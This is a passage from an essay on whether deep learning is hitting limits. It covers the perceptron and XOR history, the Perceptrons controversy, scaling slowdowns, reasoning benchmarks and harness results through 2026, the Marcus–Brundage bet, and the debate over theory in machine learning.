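The dispute about modules rests on an older one about how much of the human mind is innate. Nativists hold that much of its basic equipment is, and Marcus includes symbol manipulation, which he considers the foundation of abstraction, causal reasoning and much of common sense. Empiricists hold that people acquire most complex abilities through general learning. Browning and LeCun describe an empiricist view in which animals relied on recognizing prey and predicting its behavior, and symbols came late, as tools for cooperation. In this view, the inner monologue grew out of words, maps and rituals.

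Success with networks can only partly support the empiricists. Buckner says that vision networks are a proof of concept that knowledge of categories can come from low-level sensory experience. They don't show that children acquire it this way. Browning and LeCun themselves say that success in AI would only partially vindicate either school.

Browning and LeCun concede an important point to the critics, that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up". They expect progress to require learning from several kinds of data, a better predictive model of the world and a larger working memory. Their dispute with Marcus is therefore about what to add to present networks, and whether people should design it or networks should learn it. They object that researchers have tried his answer, hybrids of networks and symbols, since the 1980s, often with worse results than plain networks,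 though they don't want anyone to stop trying. LeCun has since said more bluntly that he does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. A critic could quote him against scaling, but he still does not favour built-in symbols.

### Four inequalities from the 1960s

Of the walls in the table, researchers understand the first one best. Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learned to classify patterns by adjusting a single layer of weights. An output unit added up its weighted inputs and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could perform a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

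For some tasks no such setting exists. "Exclusive or" requires the output to be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, so the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ t
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > t
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > t
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

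The middle two conditions together imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so more examples or a faster machine would make no difference.

One hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and also receives both inputs directly, each with a weight of 1.

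| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit h | Total: x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT extended such results to whole images in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied machines whose feature detectors each see a small part of the image, and asked whether such a machine could tell if a figure was in one piece. Some figures are in two pieces, become one piece if either the left end or the right end is altered, and are in two pieces again if both ends are altered. If no detector sees both ends, the effects of the two alterations on the total add together. Each alteration alone must raise the total above the threshold, so making both must raise it further, but the total must then be below the threshold for the machine to answer correctly, which is the same contradiction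 as before.

The proof explained the limit completely, and it suggested a remedy, since the contradiction disappears once some unit can respond to both inputs together. But it did not show how to train such a unit. In the example above, a person chose the −2. Researchers had known about this gap for years. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" to illustrate the limits of a single layer, noted that more layers would overcome them, and reported that nobody knew how to teach the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so their slopes were zero nearly everywhere, which is the same difficulty that Marcus's symbolic module presents. Back-propagation became practical with units that respond smoothly. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) describes a network of the new type that learned "exclusive or" after 2,232 training cycles. He wondered whether to be more impressed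 that it had learned at all or that it had taken so long.

### How one layer came to stand for all networks

Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to networks with more layers was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. But Olazaran found that people widely took their book to show that neural networks as a whole were not worth pursuing.

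Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had regarded the single layer as a "temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final structure. He added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, which was another task the perceptron couldn't do, so failing it didn't count against a model of human perception.

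Few researchers were left to take up his argument. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters, which proved useful in antennas, telephone lines and modems. Rosenblatt continued, but his main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, and he never obtained the much larger sums that the defence agency ARPA (later DARPA) was spending on symbolic AI. He died in 1971. Symbolic AI also benefited from the digital computer. Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary programs could easily handle the patterns that perceptrons could not.

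Olazaran concludes that people generalized from single-layer networks to all networks for social rather than logical reasons. In a later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes the accepted reading of *Perceptrons* to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. He assumes from the start that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, so his method was likely to lead him to a social explanation. His interviews also support a plainer one. Widrow told him that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several layers, and that he left the field because they never succeeded. Nobody had proved that such networks were a dead end, but in 1969 that belief matched the experience of people who had wanted them to work.

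Papert admitted in 1988 that some hostility lay behind the research, and that he and Minsky had objected to the funding of neural networks for practical uses. He also said that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do, and blamed the verdict on a culture in AI of seeking universal judgements about mechanisms. Olazaran points out that neural networks were back in favour by then, which gave Papert a reason to distance himself from the verdict. In 1981 Minsky was still saying that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons.

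Critics today can make the same unsupported generalization from one design to others. The sixteen reading models that Jia and Liang fooled with distractor sentences were a particular kind of network, trained in a particular way. Even if their failure were as well established as the perceptron's, it would be weak evidence about a different design.

### Why passed walls are weak evidence

Defenders can make the opposite mistake by defining "deep learning" too broadly. A single-layer perceptron can't compute "exclusive or", so researchers used a different network that could. This counts as a success for neural networks because the name covers both designs. If "deep learning" also covers whatever architecture comes next, the prediction that it will overcome its limits is almost impossible to disprove. Marcus's use of "hybrid" creates the same problem.

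Researchers also overcame the earlier limits in different ways. Computing "exclusive or" required another layer and a way to train it. By 2012 researchers had both, and a convolutional network trained by back-propagation had been reading handwritten digits since around 1990. They had mostly lacked ImageNet's million photographs and fast graphics chips. Some newer training techniques helped, such as switching off random units to discourage memorization, but no new theory of learning was needed. So a field can sometimes get past a limit without explaining it. But more data and faster chips would not have enabled a single-layer perceptron to compute "exclusive or". Whether they will help again depends on the kind of limit, and nobody has a proof about symbolic reasoning like the 1960s proof about perceptrons. Marcus acknowledged in a 2018 Nautilus essay that nobody had formally proved limits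 on deep learning, though he thought there was strong suggestive evidence for some.

Even if the walls were all alike, four would not be many. A standard formula for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no opinion about the success rate and puts the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Four successes out of four give a 5/6 chance, or about 83%, that networks will overcome the next wall. That would justify some optimism, but the real uncertainty is greater than the remaining one in six, because the walls were not alike and Browning and LeCun chose them after networks had already overcome them.

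Supporters of symbolic AI could once point to encouraging successes too. Chauvet recalls that the Logic Theorist, a program from the 1950s, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. Other successes followed, but they did not keep symbolic AI from running into what Browning and LeCun call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the enormous difficulty of writing down what experts know.

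Chauvet reads the same history as a cycle, repeated about every 30 years since 1958, in which early triumphs lead to philosophical criticism and then to unexpected difficulties or stagnation. He placed the start of a third round of criticism in 2018. The pattern is no better a basis for forecasting than the defenders' list, because only two cycles have been completed and GPT-3 appeared two years after his paper. It does show that a hurdle can last for decades, since some 25 years passed between Hawkins's review and the wide adoption of back-propagation.

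Papert learned from the episode to respect how hard it is to know what a machine can't do. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years before starting their book, but some of their intuitions about this very simple machine still took years to prove, and others turned out to be seriously flawed.

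## Whether progress has stalled since the first warnings

Marcus's Nautilus essay drew ridicule in 2022. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and that LeCun joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. By the end of 2024, people inside the leading companies were describing diminishing returns. Whether this was the wall Marcus had warned of depends on what had slowed.

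### A disappointing training run

In September 2024 OpenAI finished the first round of training on Orion, a very large new model. Two people familiar with the matter said that Orion missed the company's target, according to the agency report in TechCentral's *Trouble ahead?* (2024). *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports anonymous employees' explanation that OpenAI had trained Orion partly on synthetic data (AI-generated text), which had made it too much like earlier models.

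Altman answered, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no evidence of levelling off but said progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the 2012 ImageNet network and later co-founded OpenAI, said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery".

These statements are easier to reconcile than they sound. The 2020 scaling law already implied diminishing returns, since ten times the parameters cut the loss by only about 16%. A company that spends ten times as much on a model can be disappointed with the result even if the curve holds. The reports included no loss figures, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Orion had fallen short of the curve or only of OpenAI's hopes. OpenAI did not share a record of its base models' perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, until late 2026, when thezvi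 noted its release in *AI #197*.

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* judged the reports technically accurate but easy to misread. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained why in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that December. The wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But developers had also begun to use computing power after training, while a model worked on a question, and Clark thought this might even have sped up progress.

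His example was OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it by having it attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusting its weights to make chains that lead to correct answers more likely. The model can then write more steps for harder problems.

By February 2025, OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus compared the model's absence to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. OpenAI had strong reasons to release it and enormous resources to build it. Its absence was reasonable evidence that larger training runs alone had produced disappointing results, but it could not show that progress had stopped, because the reasoning models had already been released.

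### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned how well those models reasoned. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on puzzles because published mathematics problems may have been in the training data. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty step by step without changing the rules, and check every move with a simulator.

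The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves

so three discs need seven moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond some point both kinds failed every time. Near that point the reasoning models also started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped.

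The results matched what Marcus had said for decades about how networks perform outside their training data. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he had already cited an earlier Apple paper with similar findings.

Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. He pointed out that the researchers required a full list of moves, which for large towers would be longer than a model can write. Some of their river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because under the puzzle's rules six pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they wrote one.

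Marcus conceded part of the point about length, but replied that models had also failed with eight discs, where the 255 moves fit easily within the limit. Occasional errors could explain much of that failure. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve three discs in 93% of attempts but eight discs in only 8%. But such errors don't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, and a conventional program doesn't make them. Lawsen's last test is awkward for both sides, because it shows that the models could produce the algorithm but succeeded by relying on exact rules to do the work, as Marcus had recommended.

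### GPT-5 and Bengio's warning

OpenAI finally released GPT-5 in August 2025. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that the launch was a disappointment, that the model scored only marginally better on benchmarks than the previous one, and that many users liked talking to it less.

The nonprofit METR measured a larger difference. METR times people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to half. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that this 50% time horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of about half in just under four months. At 80% reliability, the horizon rose from 20 to 25 minutes. If those rates continued, the 50% horizon would double in six or seven months and the 80% horizon in about a year, though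 two models are too few to establish a trend.

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 probably came from its name. GPT-5 was a very large advance on GPT-4, which could manage only tasks that take a person a few minutes. But OpenAI had already released most of that improvement in models with other names, such as o1 and o3.

Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence that November. Around the turn of 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He meant an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution, and he warned that it could cause a financial crash. But he called this a "minority scenario" and thought continued progress was more likely.

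### The measured record to late 2026

Results since then favour Bengio's more likely scenario.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 series, July 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

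The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks. It assumes, roughly, that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, but rates of increase can be compared. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 15 a year between GPT-5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress was uneven across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index but scored 164 on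 software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, who in 2017 had seen diminishing returns in vision and speech, designed it with colleagues to test how well systems handle unfamiliar problems. Their 2025 paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, reported the 3.0% score, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported the 92.5% score fourteen months later. The Nautilus essay said that scaling was starting to falter on reasoning, among other qualities. Reasoning has since improved dramatically, though not only because of larger training runs.

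METR's time horizons need more careful interpretation. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. A correction in March then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year.

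Statisticians and amateurs have also checked the METR curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the curve may have overstated progress, but this doesn't explain the growth beyond 30 minutes.

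*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test for the possible bias of METR giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong.

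Some evidence suggests that progress has accelerated. According to Thomas in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, METR estimated in a separate study of Anthropic that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic built the index behind this estimate, some of the models were never released, and parts of the evidence remain secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts the acceleration but grants that the public models alone would support a picture of steady progress with one jump, which is still not a plateau.

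### Where the critics still have evidence

Critics have a stronger case on reliability. METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, approximately as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance falls. GPT-5's original figures of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% imply a k of about 0.8. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly 30 seconds. Nobody measured that figure, and Fithian's results suggest that the curve fits short tasks poorly. Still, it shows how a model that can often do two hours of work might not be safe to leave alone for two minutes.

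Newer models still give inconsistent results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and public data correctly on all five attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 91%. More likely, the model always gets some questions right and often fails on others. This would be less of a problem if users could tell which questions it gets right reliably.

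Very capable models also make elementary mistakes. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company at 70 to 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He still expected abilities to remain "jagged".

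Faults in the benchmarks can produce an apparent plateau as easily as an apparent advance. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which made models look weaker than they were. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training, which made them look stronger. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and issued a corrected set.

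In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more basic objection. They argue that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high benchmark scores don't establish it. This is a good reason not to treat 92.5% on a puzzle test as proof of general intelligence, but it isn't evidence that models have stopped improving.

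Open-ended work provides more direct evidence of a gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

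Benchmark scores may rise fastest on the kind of work that developers can most easily train for. Training reasoning models works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and these tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks in this way. He reports that the length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The length still grew, but the slower growth supports the critics' claim that the headline curves exaggerate what the systems can do at work.

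### Marcus's position in 2026

In January 2026 Marcus summed up his view in *Let's be honest, Generative AI isn't going all that well*, writing that language models can't be trusted, that much of what they do is memorization, that they add little measurable value, and that scaling "isn't going all that well, anymore". As evidence of their low value, he cited a finding that AI could do only about 2.5% of the jobs in a test of remote work. Stephan, in *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren*, attributes to him the stronger claim that language models have technical limits they will never cross, however much data developers feed them.

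By November, Marcus was writing mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and CoreWeave's 54%. He argued that AI companies use such similar methods that none can keep a lead, so prices fall while training becomes more expensive. He worried that Nvidia, under an interim chief executive, would stop financing its own customers. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, he wrote that the bubble had probably burst. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

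The "unraveling" post contains only a few sentences of technical claims. Marcus says that models remain unreliable and follow instructions poorly, and that companies are rehiring people they had replaced with AI. He also suggests that AI-written code caused a large Microsoft outage, but offers no evidence. He concedes that the systems may be improving, but perhaps "not fast enough" to justify the investment.

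The results on reliability and open-ended work give the first two claims some support. But we can't tell from falling share prices whether models have stopped improving. Profits can be poor even when progress is rapid, because if several companies improve equally quickly, none may be able to charge much. Fortune (2025) cites the economist Carlota Perez on earlier technological revolutions that had bubbles and crashes but still left behind railways and personal computers. A crash could slow later research by making computing power harder to finance, but that would be a financial limit rather than a limit of deep learning.

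### Who can claim the progress

Marcus can accept much of the progress without giving up his argument, because he thinks the companies have quietly adopted his remedy. Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he said that they have all been surrounding their language models with conventional programs since late 2023. He thinks they don't admit it because they staked their reputations on neural networks and because a simple story attracts investors. Amodei still told that simple story in February 2026, when he said that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and training time.

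The program around a model, called a harness, controls what information reaches the model and carries out the model's requests. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. This doesn't show that conventional programming produces most of the assistant's ability, because lines of code are a poor measure of where an ability comes from. Infobae points out that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model supplies the expert knowledge. In the expert systems of the 1980s, people had to write that knowledge down as rules.

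Training on reasoning fits the defenders' account best. Exact programs check the answers during training, but their checks are used to adjust the network's weights, and the network itself generates the chain of thought. Browning and LeCun had argued that networks could learn to use symbols this way. Longer computation mostly means running the same network for more steps. A code interpreter, which runs programs that the network writes, is much closer to what Marcus proposed. But the network initiates and writes these programs, whereas people wrote AutoAscend's rules for NetHack.

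If built-in symbolic rules were responsible for the gains, removing them should reduce performance. The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a rough test. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked on problems that people had translated into Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some of the problems took up to three days. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

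The score rose without a formal checker in the system, which is strong evidence that olympiad-level proofs do not require one. It is weaker evidence about training, since the problems differed between the two years and the companies did not fully disclose their methods. The scores also don't reflect that the checker, Lean, guarantees a proof is correct, whereas human graders had to read the 2025 proofs. Marcus's argument for symbols in formal verification therefore still holds, even if he is wrong about reasoning.

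The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter. This benchmark consists of small games without instructions, in which a system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that figure alongside a score of 62.7% for the same model. The two come from different harnesses:

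| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form people can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 37-point difference between the two best scores therefore comes from conventional software. But neither harness, as ARC Prize describes them, contains rules for playing the games. The better one mainly keeps the network's earlier work available for reuse. So Astra is a poor example of a network improved by built-in symbolic rules, though it does show that a model's score can depend heavily on the program around it.

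Longer computation also helped much more when memory was poor. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard harness and almost nothing with the other harness, where the score was already near 100%.

ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus can argue from this that success required symbols, but the observation better fits Browning and LeCun's account, in which the network learned to use symbols without a built-in module. It does not show that Astra applies its rules as exactly as a program would.

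There is more direct evidence that hand-built symbolic methods still add something. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that solves ARC puzzles by searching for short programs that fit the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 problems for $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they say is better than either system alone. Large language models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2, so the hybrid's main advantage may be its cost.

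Marcus is right that many current products combine networks with conventional code, and the disappointments of 2024 support his warning that larger training runs would not be enough. But hybrids don't account for all of the later progress. Much of it came from training networks to reason, and the 2025 olympiad results did not depend on a formal checker. The remaining disagreement is partly about how broadly to define a hybrid.

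### The bet on 2027

Marcus has also staked money on a forecast with a deadline. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its humour and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
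2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
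8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91%. But in an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance.

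Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten require prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries, so he needs at least one of those even if AI manages everything else. Marcus could therefore win against systems that understand films, write sound legal briefs and produce thousands of lines of correct code. We would learn little from such a win about whether deep learning had hit a wall. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

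Several tasks test the reliability that Marcus says is missing. For the proofs, the suggested standard is 20 correct translations out of 20. A system that translates each proof correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 54% of the time. Other tasks leave more to the judges, who must decide what counts as "reliably" and whether a book deserves a Pulitzer. The judges may also count a task nobody has attempted as feasible if it would need only modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

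The outcome of the bet can't show who deserves credit for the progress. The terms forbid using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, and they don't exclude code interpreters, proof checkers or harnesses. Brundage could therefore win because of a hybrid system, which would also confirm what Marcus has said about hybrids since 2022.

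## Whether the lack of a theory holds deep learning back

Deep learning can advance without a complete theory of why training works, since networks improved enormously between 2012 and 2026 while nobody had one. But some of that progress might have come sooner with a theory, and some of the remaining faults might persist because there isn't one.

Researchers argued about this publicly in December 2017. The machine learning conference NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had given its test of time award to a 2007 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht. The paper described how to approximate kernel machines with little computation. Kernel machines are a family of methods with well-understood mathematics. According to the AI news site Synced (2017), Rahimi, who worked at Google, told the conference, "Machine learning has become alchemy."

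### The alchemy dispute

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by "alchemy" they had meant a way of working that produced practical results, and had not intended an insult. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". They were asking mainly for better experiments, like those physicists use to isolate one cause at a time, and only secondarily for mathematics.

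In one of their examples, engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. If someone then substitutes an algorithm that reduces the training error faster, the network may do worse on new data, because the engineers had in effect fitted its design to the old algorithm. Engineers therefore can't safely improve one part at a time, as Bottou had said aircraft designers can.

Another example of unexplained fragility in training turned out to be an ordinary software bug. A small change in how a program rounded numbers had ruined a training run. A colleague found that the program had rounded one setting of the training algorithm from 0.999 to 1, which made it divide by zero. But Rahimi and Recht stood by two other reports, in which merely adding up numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution.

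In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought demanding theory first had already done harm. Researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, because nobody could guarantee that training a network would reach the lowest possible loss. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

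In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important. He said the problem was that experts couldn't teach the intuitions they had built up, because they talked about whole models rather than small building blocks. When LeCun told him to work on the theory himself, he replied that a small group had found it hard to make progress and that his talk had been a plea for help.

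LeCun is right that a field can throw away a good method by insisting on proofs. But patience alone would not have produced the 2012 ImageNet network in 2000, when researchers still lacked the data and the chips. His steam engine also shows what a theory can add after the invention. Thermodynamics eventually gave engineers an upper limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings / temperature of the steam)

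Thermodynamics lets engineers calculate the maximum efficiency of a steam engine from the temperatures of its steam and surroundings. With steam at 450 K and surroundings at 300 K, no engine can turn more than one third of its heat into work, however well the piston is machined, but hotter steam raises the limit. Engineers can therefore tell which limits are walls and what would move them. Nobody can do the same calculation for a neural network.

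### Networks that could memorize anything

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, published earlier in 2017, had made the gap in the theory hard to ignore. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and gave each one a random label, so a picture of a ship might be marked "frog". A standard image network still learned the assigned label of every training photograph. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training photograph, but it got about 86% of new ones right, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization.

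The standard explanation of generalization had relied on limited capacity. If a model can compute only a few different functions, it is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck, so a good fit suggests that it has found a real pattern. In one simple version of the argument, the gap between the error on new data and the error on training data is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

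where H is the number of functions the model can compute and n is the number of examples. Zhang's network had about 1.65 million weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, H could be as large as 2 to the power of 53 million, and the formula allows a gap of about 19. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this is no guarantee at all.

The experiment with random labels showed that ordinary training can find functions that fit pure noise, which left little hope that a cleverer way of counting would give a smaller number. The network, the photographs and the training procedure were the same with real and random labels, so an explanation based only on the network's capacity has to predict the same result for both. A better explanation has to consider the structure of the data and which function training finds among the many that fit it.

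### What theorists have explained since

Classical statistics predicts that error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the error can fall a second time once the model grows past the size needed to fit every training example, a pattern called double descent.

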